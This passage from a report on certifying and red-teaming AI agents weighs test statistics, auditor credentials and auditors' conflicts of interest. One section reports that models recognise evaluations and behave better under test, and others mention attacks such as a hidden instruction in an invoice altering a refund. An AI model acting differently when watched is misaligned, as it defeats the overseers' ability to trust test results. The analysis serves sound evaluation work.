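Companies with an AIUC-1 certificate tend to publish the number of tests but not the results. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026) reproduces a press release in which the automation software company UiPath reports more than 2,000 technical evaluations. The release doesn't break down the tests by product, but the certificate covers at least three products, so an even split would give each fewer than 700.

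ElevenLabs (2026) reported in February that AIUC-1 certification subjects a system to more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. On its website, ElevenLabs says its voice agents underwent exactly 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment". It doesn't say how many tests the agents failed, how many were variants of one another or who graded them.

According to Limebear, AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and the certified company receives a full breakdown, which a buyer or insurer can ask for. The public registry is no substitute. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Recraft* (2026), the entry for a design tool, gives a date, a version number and a general description of AIUC-1, but no scores.

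Limebear also reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, needed less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests for its voice agent. That makes testing affordable for small vendors, but it is very little time to explain a business to outsiders. A customer should therefore ask how many of the scenarios involved the company's own data and tools and how many came from a general collection.

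### What 5,000 clean tests prove

In the best case, an agent passes all 5,000 tests and the grader makes no mistakes. If the tests were independent, the formula used for the auditor's samples, with 5,000 in place of 25, would give 95% confidence that the agent fails no more than about 0.06% of such tests, or 6 in every 10,000.

Real tests are rarely independent. To reach 5,000, a tester might write 100 types of attack and have a program generate 50 variants of each. If the agent resists one forged invoice, it will probably resist a forged invoice with a different date as well, so the second test adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they use a formula for the effective sample size:

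effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of tests, m is the number of variants per type and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a type. When ρ is 0, results for variants of one attack are no more alike than results for unrelated attacks, and when ρ is 1, all 50 variants succeed or fail together. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the effective sample is 5,000 ÷ 25.5, or about 196, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.06% to about 1.5%.

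| Correlation within a type | Effective sample | Highest failure rate still plausible after 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 847 | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of 25, and press releases don't include enough information to tell which row applies. The tester can't estimate ρ from a campaign without failures either, because every result is the same, and must instead use earlier rounds or tests of similar agents in which some attacks succeeded. The formula is also approximate when there are no failures, so the figures give only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

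Adding more variants of each attack type barely increases the effective sample. If the tester doubled the variants to 100 per type, for 10,000 tests in all, the effective sample at a ρ of 0.5 would rise only from 196 to 198. Keeping the total at 5,000 but using 200 types with 25 variants each would raise the effective sample to about 385 and halve the bound to 0.8%. The number of distinct attack types should therefore matter much more to a buyer than the total number of tests.

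Grader error and dividing the tests into categories weaken the result further. If the grader misses one failure in five, each bound rises by about a quarter. Splitting 5,835 tests evenly among 14 categories leaves about 417 in each. A perfect score in one category then rules out only failure rates above about 0.7%, even if all the tests are independent.

The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If none of the 100 types involved a forged receipt, 5,000 passes provide almost no evidence of how the agent would handle one.

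### Attackers who adapt and failures that are rare

A refund agent can score well on a fixed list of 5,000 test messages and still be easy for a patient fraudster to exploit. The list stays the same whatever the agent replies, whereas a fraudster can see whether he received the money and, if he didn't, change his story and try again.

Testers reply that they can adapt too. Many campaigns include skilled people, or attacking programs, that revise each attempt after reading the agent's answer. But two teams will try different things, so their results are hard to compare across vendors. A sensible campaign uses a fixed set of tests for comparison and an adaptive team to search for new weaknesses. It also reports how many hours or attempts the adaptive team needed for its first success. "Nobody got a refund in 80 hours of work by four experienced testers" is useful to an underwriter even though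 it isn't a rate.

Even a large set of tests can miss a rare failure. Suppose the agent reveals the shop's whole customer list once in every 20,000 conversations. There is a 78% chance that 5,000 independent tests would miss this, but an agent that handles 41,000 refunds in three months would do it about twice. To show that the failure happens less than once in 100,000 conversations, the tester would need about 300,000 independent tests with no failures.

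The failures that matter most to an insurer may also be getting worse. Trout and colleagues point out that the worst incidents have gone from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026. They find that agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their capabilities. An average over thousands of ordinary tests would hide the worst failures.

For severe failures, testers can assume that an attack has already worked instead of estimating how often one would. They take control of the agent's account and see how much they can do with it. If the account can read only the logged-in customer's records, nobody can use it to get the whole customer list, however persuasive their message to the agent. This test gives the insurer a maximum loss, which it can often use even without knowing how often attacks succeed. The test works less well for harm done in words,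 such as dangerous advice about a product, because permission settings don't limit what the agent can write.

### Agents that behave differently under test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.6 model sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was being evaluated. Upstox, an Indian investment platform, reported that this suspicion had a "moderate effect", generally making the model more compliant with safety expectations.

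Anthropic had already withheld some results for this reason. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes its documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model showed many signs of recognising all three scenarios in a test of extreme misconduct, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. The test consisted of many similar variants of those scenarios, so its trials were also correlated.

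Anthropic replied that it could still learn about important problems in Opus 4.6 because it had improved its tests, could partly inspect the model's internal workings and had watched its behaviour in pilot deployments. The refund vendor can also improve its tests and run pilots, but it probably can't inspect the internal workings of another company's model, and an outside tester usually can't either.

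Making tests realistic is the cheapest remedy. A model can easily detect a test if the customer's name is Test User 7 and every order dates from the same morning. Testers can copy the typing errors, odd order histories and abrupt endings of real conversations, after removing personal details. They can then compare the agent's behaviour in the test with a sample of its real conversations. If it refuses 9% of borderline refund requests in the test but 4% of similar requests from real customers, the test score overstates how strict it is in practice.

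This comparison works only for events common enough to appear in the sample. It can't show whether the agent would treat a rare, elaborate fraud differently if it believed the money was real.

### Several agents at once

The shop might also use a second agent to check for fraud, and some customers may have their own agents to request refunds. Each agent could pass its own tests and still fail when it interacts with the others. For example, the refund agent might pay a claim because it received no fraud warning, when the fraud checker only reviews claims that the refund agent sends it. A customer's agent might also rephrase a rejected claim 300 times in an evening, even if nobody intended an attack.

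AIUC recommends that recurring tests of agents in finance cover interactions between agents and recovery from failures. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require chaos testing where it applies. In chaos testing, testers break parts of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. For the shop, a tester could switch off the fraud checker for ten minutes and count the refunds that go out unchecked.

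Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical, because ten agents form 45 pairs and the vendor doesn't know which agents its customers will use next month. Testers can cover the pairs that the shop itself has connected. They can treat any other outside agent as an untrusted customer that is fast, persistent and possibly under somebody else's control. They can then check that the caps on refunds per order and per hour still hold when several such agents write at once.

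## Who is qualified to certify

Anyone can set up a firm that audits or attacks AI agents, so buyers need a way to tell whether a firm is competent. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers when it published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. It reported that hundreds of British firms sell AI assurance, that many of them also develop AI, and that qualified auditors are scarce. BSI sells accredited certification, so it benefits when buyers distrust its cheaper rivals. But accreditation is generally voluntary, and a firm can sell certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, without it.

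### The accreditation chain

If a shop has never heard of the certifier that issued the refund vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it can check whether a national accreditation body has assessed that certifier. These bodies include ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom, NABCB in India, and JAS-ANZ in Australia and New Zealand. They follow ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and evaluate one another under international agreements so that an accredited certificate from one country is recognized in another.

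The accreditation body first compares the certifier's procedures with ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, for AI, with ISO/IEC 42006. On NABCB's checklist, the certifier names the procedure that meets each clause, and NABCB's assessors mark whether the procedure complies. Assessors also watch the certifier's auditors at work. Singapore's accreditation council schedules these witnessed assessments before it first accredits a certifier and during the accreditation cycle (SAC, 2023). Assessors can see, for example, whether an auditor checks the live configuration of an AI agent's refund tool or only reads the policy document.

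Other kinds of firm have parallel routes.

| Kind of firm | Main standard | Who checks the firm | What the recognition covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | An accreditation body | Certifying how a company manages its AI |
| Certifier of products, processes or services | ISO/IEC 17065 | An accreditation body | Certifying products under a named scheme |
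| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | An accreditation body | Carrying out named tests |
| CPA firm that issues SOC 2 reports | The AICPA's attestation standards | State licensing boards and peer reviewers | Giving an opinion on a company's controls |

ISO/IEC 17065 is probably the closest fit for AIUC-1, because an AIUC-1 certificate covers a specific system. ISO (2025) notes that product schemes under ISO/IEC 17065 can also use ISO/IEC 42006. If AIUC sought accreditation by this route, an outside body would assess AIUC as a certifier. Zeltser observes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC currently calls AIUC-1 a standard on its own authority.

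A state board licenses each CPA firm, and about every three years another CPA firm reviews a sample of its work under the AICPA's peer review programme. If the firm issues SOC reports, the sample must include at least one such engagement. The result is a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail, and a buyer can ask for the latest report. A pass is decent evidence that the firm plans and documents its work properly, but much weaker evidence that it understands AI agents, because the reviewers are accountants checking compliance with accounting standards.

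Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is recent. ANAB granted its first in September 2024, according to Sensiba. In November 2025, BSI announced that it had received the first from UKAS, after already being accredited by the Dutch accreditation body (BSI, 2025). By September 2026, JAS-ANZ had accredited only four certifiers for the standard (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*). Many accredited certifiers therefore have only a short record in AI, and a buyer should ask how many ISO/IEC 42001 audits the firm has finished.

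ANAB publishes the names of certifiers that apply for accreditation and responds to comments it receives within 30 days of the application. A vendor that has had a bad experience with an applicant can report it then. Certifiers must also tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is still in force and what it covers, except in rare cases, for reasons such as security. A shop can therefore email the certifier to check the refund vendor's certificate.

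It is less clear how often an accreditation body disciplines a weak certifier. ANAB's record of suspensions for management systems lists eight from 2022 to 2025. The stated reason is "voluntary" for six, financial for one and conflicts in Ukraine for one. None concerns ISO/IEC 42001, and none is attributed to poor auditing. ANAB may correct most problems before suspension is needed, and a certifier in trouble may choose voluntary suspension. But the record gives an insurer little reason to assume that a careless certifier would soon lose its accreditation.

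### The minimum for an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor

ISO/IEC 42006 sets the following minimums for each auditor, as NABCB reproduces them.

| Subject | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Education | University level, or equivalent professional training |
| Work in information technology or data protection | Four years, full time |
| Work related to AI systems | One year |
| Training that covers AI management system audits | 24 hours |
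| Audit experience in the last five years | Ten audit days, or three audits that include both stages |
| Upkeep | Continuing professional development and audits |

The auditor must have gained the audit experience under a more senior auditor, and it must include at least one surveillance audit and one initial or recertification audit. It doesn't have to involve AI, since audits against ISO 9001, the quality management standard, also count. Someone could therefore meet the audit requirement with ten days of quality management audits, and the training requirement with a three-day course. The text is also unclear on whether the year with AI can be one of the four years in information technology.

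The audit team leader must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, from scoping to the formal report. Those audits must have been supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

When ISO published these rules in July 2025, very few people could have met the last condition, because ANAB had accredited its first certifier only ten months earlier. The standard therefore lets team leaders count three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, instead of three against ISO/IEC 42001. The exception lasts for up to two years "after the year of publication", which most naturally means until the end of 2027. Until then, an accredited certifier can send the refund vendor a team leader who has never audited an AI management system.

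Information-security auditors can reasonably do part of the job of certifying an AI agent. An auditor who has checked access rights at fifty companies will know how to find out who can change the agent's refund limit, but may not know what to ask about the vendor's choice of model or its tests for whether the agent invents policies.

The certifier must also check what its auditors know. Every auditor needs to understand basic AI concepts and the client's line of business. The team as a whole must understand machine-learning methods, data quality, bias, risk assessment and software development, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. For the refund vendor, one auditor might know online retail and another might know language models. If neither did, the certifier could bring in a technical expert to advise them, but the expert could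 not act as an auditor.

The people who review the audit report need the same experience as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision can have more general knowledge, as long as someone else has reviewed the report. The certifier may hire individual outside auditors, but it may not outsource an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to another firm.

Certifiers must carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. This covers injury, property damage and financial loss arising from failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that it is not product liability insurance. The certifier's policy is unlikely to repay a shop for refunds that its agent sent by mistake.

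### What these rules leave out

An auditor can meet all of these requirements without ever having attacked an AI agent. That is reasonable for an audit of a management system, where the auditor mainly checks that the vendor tests its agent regularly and acts on the results. But it is a problem if a buyer takes the auditor's credential as evidence that the tests were good.

Suppose the refund vendor shows the auditor a report showing that the agent passed 5,000 hostile tests. A good tester would ask how many distinct types of attack the tests contained, who graded them and whether the payment tool was connected. An auditor who meets every minimum requirement might file the report as evidence of regular testing without asking these questions. The certifier could add a technical expert with experience of prompt injection, but the minimum requirements don't oblige it to.

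The minimums also measure time spent more than skill. ISO/IEC 17021-1 partly makes up for this by requiring a competent evaluator to watch each new auditor conduct an audit, and by requiring further on-site evaluations. However, an evaluator who watches an auditor question the vendor's staff may not notice the 17 refunds missing from the log. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* notes that audit quality also depends on suitable procedures and quality control, so a certifier with well-qualified staff can still do poor work.

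Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI companies to have deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance. They accept that a single firm will often lack some of this expertise, and suggest subcontracting or forming consortia to supply it. The ban on outsourcing in ISO/IEC 42006 makes that difficult within an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. A vendor can get much the same result by hiring the certifier and the testers separately and asking the certifier to include someone on the audit team who can read the testers' report critically.

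### How AIUC accredits auditors

Under AIUC-1, AIUC accredits the audit firms itself. Sensiba, an accounting firm, first received provisional accreditation, which it said meant that a witness audit was under way. In a witness audit, the firm shows that it can audit to AIUC-1's standards. Full accreditation was to follow when the audit was complete, and Sensiba (2026) announced on November 4 that it had become fully accredited.

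The method resembles the witnessed assessments that national accreditation bodies use, and watching a firm at work is a better check than reading its application. But in its account, Sensiba doesn't identify the witness or explain what would count as failing. It mentions a single audit, and one audit of a voice agent, for example, may reveal little about how the firm would audit an agent that handles payments. AIUC-1's July release doesn't set minimum years of experience for auditors either. A vendor can ask AIUC for its accreditation criteria, and AIUC should be willing to provide them, because it told the Financial Stability Board that assessors' competence should be transparent.

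When an audit firm has provisional status, the vendor's audit may be the one that decides whether the firm qualifies. The firm will probably take extra care over it, but the vendor should still find out beforehand what happens to its certificate if AIUC is dissatisfied with the firm's work.

The firms that have announced a role in AIUC-1 audits do not all have the same status.

| Firm | Announced status |
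|---|---|
| Schellman | First authorised auditor, February 2026 |
| Sensiba | Fully accredited, November 2026 |
| Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind | Members of the "auditor ecosystem", according to Sensiba, which doesn't specify whether their accreditation is provisional or full |
| BSI | Offers the audit of operational controls, without mentioning accreditation by AIUC |
| LRQA | Pilot partner |

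When LRQA announced its partnership, it was looking for pilot clients and did not call itself an accredited auditor. AIUC keeps a public list of accredited auditors. A firm's status can change within months, so a vendor should check the list on the day it signs a contract.

ANAB accredited Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001, and only AIUC authorised the firm for AIUC-1. The wiki page *AIUC-1 — AI Agent Certification Standard* mistakenly calls Schellman the "first ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor". Schellman (2026) stated both facts correctly in its announcement, but put them in the same sentence.

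The partnership between the AICPA and AIUC may give accounting firms a larger role. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the new service as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. If so, only a licensed CPA firm could sign the SOC 2 part. Schellman and Sensiba are both CPA firms, so they could sign it. They also hold ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.

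The testers' qualifications are harder to check than the auditors'. For five of AIUC-1's six testing requirements, the vendor should appoint testers with relevant technical capabilities and keep records of their qualifications and independence. The July release doesn't define "relevant" or set a minimum, and the controls for B001, on resistance to attack, don't mention qualifications. AIUC runs the certification tests, so the qualifications in the vendor's file should be those of AIUC's staff. An insurer can ask to see this file. A useful file would name the people who designed the refund attacks and describe similar agents they had tested.

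### How to judge a red-team firm

There appears to be no dedicated licence for testing AI agents by attacking them. A firm may hold credentials from related fields, but each covers only part of the work.

Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 suits repeatable tests. The accreditation body checks that the laboratory has validated its methods, employs competent staff and accounts for uncertainty in its results. A laboratory could seek accreditation for sending a fixed set of 500 hostile messages to a refund agent and grading the resulting payments. Accreditation would help in comparing two such agents, because the accreditation body would presumably want to know how often the grader is wrong.

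Accreditation is less suited to testers who mount adaptive attacks, because their skill lies in trying something new after each failure. It also covers only particular tests. A laboratory accredited to test encryption hardware hasn't shown that it can manipulate an AI customer-service agent into issuing a refund, so a buyer should check that the laboratory's scope of accreditation names the relevant test.

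CREST, an international non-profit body for the security-testing industry, accredits companies and examines individual testers. When accrediting a company, it reviews matters such as how the company conducts tests and protects clients' data. Its best-known credentials are for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into networks and software. Much of that skill carries over to agents. For example, a good penetration tester might discover that an agent's refund tool accepts the same order number twice if the requests arrive a millisecond apart. But a traditional penetration test may never involve manipulating a language model with text, so the buyer should ask what experience each tester has testing agents.

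A firm's published record can be better evidence than either credential. It might include attacks that other researchers have reproduced, weaknesses that software companies have credited the firm with finding, or a high place in an open competition. These show that somebody at the firm could find real flaws at the time, but not how often the firm finds nothing, and that person may have left. Attacks on models from early 2025 are also weak evidence of skill against current ones. A buyer should ask for the names of the people who will do the work and for an anonymised report from a similar job.

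The most direct check is a short trial. The refund vendor could make a copy of its agent, plant ten weaknesses that its engineers have confirmed they can exploit, and give each candidate two days to find them. One weakness might let a customer claim a refund on a stranger's order, and another might let a hidden instruction in an invoice change the amount.

Suppose one firm finds eight of the ten weaknesses and another finds three. With so few planted, the first firm's true detection rate for weaknesses of this kind could be from 44% to 97%, and the second's from 7% to 65%. The ranges overlap, so the trial doesn't prove that the first firm is better, but most buyers would reasonably choose it. The vendor should also count any weaknesses the candidates find that its engineers did not plant, because a firm that finds three planted weaknesses and two real ones may be the better choice.

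### Public routes in the EU, the UK and the United States

Governments have begun to decide who may check AI systems, but a refund vendor cannot yet get a licensed certifier through any of the three routes below.

In the European Union, a notified body is an organisation that a member state designates to assess products before they go on sale. The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems, including certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider assesses its own system. An agent that only answers shoppers and issues refunds would normally fall outside the high-risk categories, so its vendor could not use a notified body's approval under the Act in place of AIUC-1.

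The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A firm that advertises itself as a notified body should be able to name the law under which a member state designated it and the kinds of product the designation covers. Designation to assess medical devices is a serious qualification for certifying medical AI, but it has little relevance to customer service agents.

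The British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It also announced an £11 million fund for innovation in assurance. The government planned to build up a profession before imposing any licence. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support the certification or registration of individual practitioners. This order makes sense because examiners can't test practitioners until there is agreement on what they should know. In the meantime, the roadmap gives buyers no list of approved firms.

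Proposals in the United States would give private verifiers more formal standing. The non-profit Fathom promotes a model in which a government would license independent verification organisations to check AI companies against agreed outcomes. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. Its original version would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

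A licence of that kind would make the choice of verifier matter more. If a certificate protected the refund vendor in court, a shop that lost money because of a poor assessment might find it harder to recover its loss. The government would therefore have to check verifiers' work closely and remove those who did it badly.

Brundage and colleagues propose two bodies that could do some of this for frontier AI. An accreditation programme would offer auditors tiered certifications with endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could qualify in security testing without being an expert in governance. A separate "auditor of auditors" would hold firms to account and could revoke their accreditation. They take as their model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. Endorsements would be particularly useful for agents,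 because few firms are equally good at auditing a change log and at attacking a model.

### Three candidates for the refund agent

Suppose it is December 2026 and the refund vendor wants an AIUC-1 certificate for its customers and test results for its insurer. It has offers from an accounting firm, a certification body and a four-person red-team firm. All three say they are qualified in AI assurance, and the vendor spends a week checking what that means.

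| Question | Accounting firm | Certification body | Red-team boutique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognises it, and for what? | A state board, as a CPA firm; AIUC, provisionally, for AIUC-1 | ANAB, for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 | CREST, for penetration testing |
| What has the proposed team done? | Twelve SOC 2 reports for payment companies; no audits of agents | Four ISO/IEC 27001 audits and one ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Tests of nine agents, three of which could move money |
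| What did its past work show? | A pass in its latest peer review | Two clients who would hire it again | Eight of ten planted weaknesses found in the trial |
| What can it give the vendor? | An AIUC-1 audit report and a SOC 2 report | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A red-team report |

The accounting firm is the only candidate that can audit for AIUC-1. Its staff have experience with payment companies and know how to compare a refund log with a processor's statement, but nobody on the team has examined an agent. The vendor should ask the firm to add a named person who can read tool-call records, and ask AIUC to confirm in writing that a provisionally accredited firm can complete the audit.

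The certification body's team leader has six years in information security and 18 months' work with AI systems. She can lead an ISO/IEC 42001 audit now because her four ISO/IEC 27001 audits count under the temporary exception. If the exception ends after 2027, she will need more ISO/IEC 42001 audits on her record to lead one in January 2028. Her firm is accredited to do these audits, but one would produce neither of the things the vendor wants this year. The vendor can keep the offer until a customer asks how it manages AI.

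The boutique has the weakest formal credentials but the best evidence that it can find flaws in a refund agent. It cannot issue an AIUC-1 certificate, and AIUC will run its own tests regardless of what the boutique finds. Its report could still be more useful to the insurer than the certificate if it includes the number of attempts, the methods and full transcripts of the worst conversations.

The vendor should hire both firms, with the boutique running two weeks of adaptive attacks before the accounting firm begins its audit. If the boutique gets a refund out of the agent by sending the same order number twice, the engineers can fix the payment tool before the auditor checks it.

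## Who pays the certifier, and other conflicts of interest

A well-qualified reviewer can still have a reason to go easy on a vendor. Under AIUC-1 the vendor chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor also pays AIUC. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist said that the companies building the agents pay by the year and decide at the end of it whether to recertify. He confirmed that prices run broadly from five figures to six. (The host, Nathan Labenz, had invested in AIUC.)

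Suppose the refund vendor pays AIUC $50,000 a year. If AIUC refuses the certificate, it may lose $200,000 in renewals over the next four years. If it certifies an agent that it should have failed, it may not learn of the mistake for years, if ever. Even an honest reviewer who wants to keep the client might stop looking for problems a little earlier.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

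The best evidence on conflicts of interest in certification comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain factories there have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

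In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
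| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits took the repeat measurements, called back-checks. They usually visited within a couple of weeks of the audit and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the second year, they also took readings at factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect back-checks.

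Audit reports under the old system turned out to be largely fictional. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73% of the factories at 75% to 100% of the legal limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges measured 59% of the factories above the limit, whereas the auditors had reported 7%. The low prices should have raised suspicion, because a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Some firms reportedly sold reports for 10,000 to 15,000, so they can't have been taking all the readings.

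Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories that had not chosen them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. The reform didn't end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed group still placed 39% of boiler readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

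Six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories in the reformed group was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories had cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters risked the most from an honest report. The average drop also depends on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

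Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. They have some weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since reported pollution jumped in the reformed group just when the bonuses began. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could simply keep the money, and even with checks, lenient firms would still win more clients unless auditors were assigned at random.

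### What carries over to AI agents

An AIUC-1 auditor has much the same incentive as the auditors in Gujarat, and the experiment there is strong evidence that changing the incentive changes the reports. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for AIUC-1, because many of the Gujarat auditors were inventing numbers. Nothing comparable has come to light about AIUC-1, where the more likely problem is an auditor who accepts a screenshot instead of opening the live configuration.

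Gujarat also had a regulator that could impose the new system. The regulator approved the changes and had members on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, an account by one of the study's funders. It could also close a factory or cut off its electricity. AIUC-1 is voluntary, so a vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor can choose another scheme or do without a certificate.

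Back-checks should transfer best. Each year, AIUC could pick one certified agent in five at random and pay a second firm to repeat part of the audit. For the refund agent, the second firm might request a $101 refund on a dummy order, reconcile one month of refunds with the payment processor's statement, and run 200 new attacks. An audit firm with ten AIUC-1 clients would have an 89% chance of at least one back-check a year. As in Gujarat, the second firm shouldn't be competing for the audits, and it should start within days of the original audit, before the vendor changes the model.

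A second laboratory can check a chimney reading by repeating it, but some of the audit is harder to check this way because two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a plan for handling incidents is adequate. Auditors' pay for accuracy should therefore depend only on findings that a second firm can reproduce, such as whether the payment tool enforces its limit.

The price of an audit is also informative. If an audit needs nine auditor-days and a competent auditor costs $1,500 a day, the work alone costs $13,500. A firm that quotes $4,000 must be planning to do much less of the work or to make its money elsewhere.

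### What ISO/IEC forbids and AIUC combines

Under the ISO/IEC rules for bodies that certify management systems, the client pays the certifier. To limit this conflict of interest, the rules restrict what else the certifier may do for the client. NABCB reproduces the rules in its checklist.

A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, and ISO/IEC 42006 forbids avoiding this ban by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment". The bans on management-system consulting and internal audits also apply to any company the certifier controls. If a related company has advised a client, the recognised safeguard is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying the client's system. Staff who have advised a client should also stay off its audits for two years.

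The certifier may not outsource audits to a consultancy or suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper if the client hired a particular consultant. It may teach public courses if they contain only generic, publicly available information. It must examine its sources of income and show that they don't compromise its judgement, but these rules don't limit the share that may come from one client.

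These rules don't bind AIUC, which certifies agentic systems rather than management systems. They are still a fair standard for judging it, because it faces the same temptations.

| ISO/IEC rule for certifiers of management systems | Arrangement under AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| No company-specific advice to clients | AIUC helps clients fix gaps, update policies and build safeguards |
| Two years between a related body's advice and certification | AIUC's help, its tests and the audit typically fit into four to eight weeks |
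| No audits by consultancies | Outside assessors such as Schellman do the audit |
| Commissions for referring clients count as a threat to impartiality | AIUC planned to earn money from insurers on policies for the companies it certifies |

The first row matters most. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC's smallest customer had two or three employees when they began working together. AIUC helped it put the required security measures in place and fix the problems found in testing. That probably made the agent safer, and a company that small may have had nobody else to ask. But AIUC then had to judge whether repairs it had helped make worked. For example, if an AIUC engineer suggests how the refund tool should check order numbers, an AIUC tester who gets past the check has found a colleague's mistake.

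In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed defining assurance of a deployment as an assessment by a function independent of the system's development and operation. The outside auditor meets that definition, but AIUC arguably doesn't when it has helped to build the safeguards. It could fix this by having another firm test whatever it helped to repair.

### The comparison with credit ratings

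Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. As the author of the standard, AIUC could leave out a requirement that too many of its clients would fail. As the tester, it could choose weaker attacks, and as the certifier, it could overlook a poor result to keep the renewal. It could also use its control of the certificate to steer vendors toward its insurance. Zeltser gives no example of AIUC doing any of these things.

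Zeltser considers credit ratings the closest precedent. Bond issuers pay agencies such as Moody's to rate their bonds, and an issuer that disliked its grade could hire another agency. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that the payments affected the ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

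The comparison fits AIUC-1 only in part. Only AIUC issues the certificate, so a vendor that fails can't take the same standard to a more lenient certifier, though it can choose among auditors and threaten to leave for another scheme. Bond investors also had little means of testing a rating themselves, whereas a large shop can run its own attacks on the refund agent before buying it.

It also matters who gets hurt when the reviewer is wrong. Law professor Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that a manufacturer can pay for its own safety tests without much harm if the people the product might injure are its buyers, because buyers at risk will insist on serious tests. Weil is writing about the most advanced AI models, which can harm people who never bought anything from the developer. The refund agent falls somewhere in between, because a shop that loses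 money on wrong refunds will demand a better test next time, but a customer whose address leaks had no say in choosing the agent.

### How much AIUC loses when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that AIUC differs from the rating agencies because it also sells insurance. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game", whereas Moody's had only its reputation at stake. As Zeltser summarises the argument, losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money.

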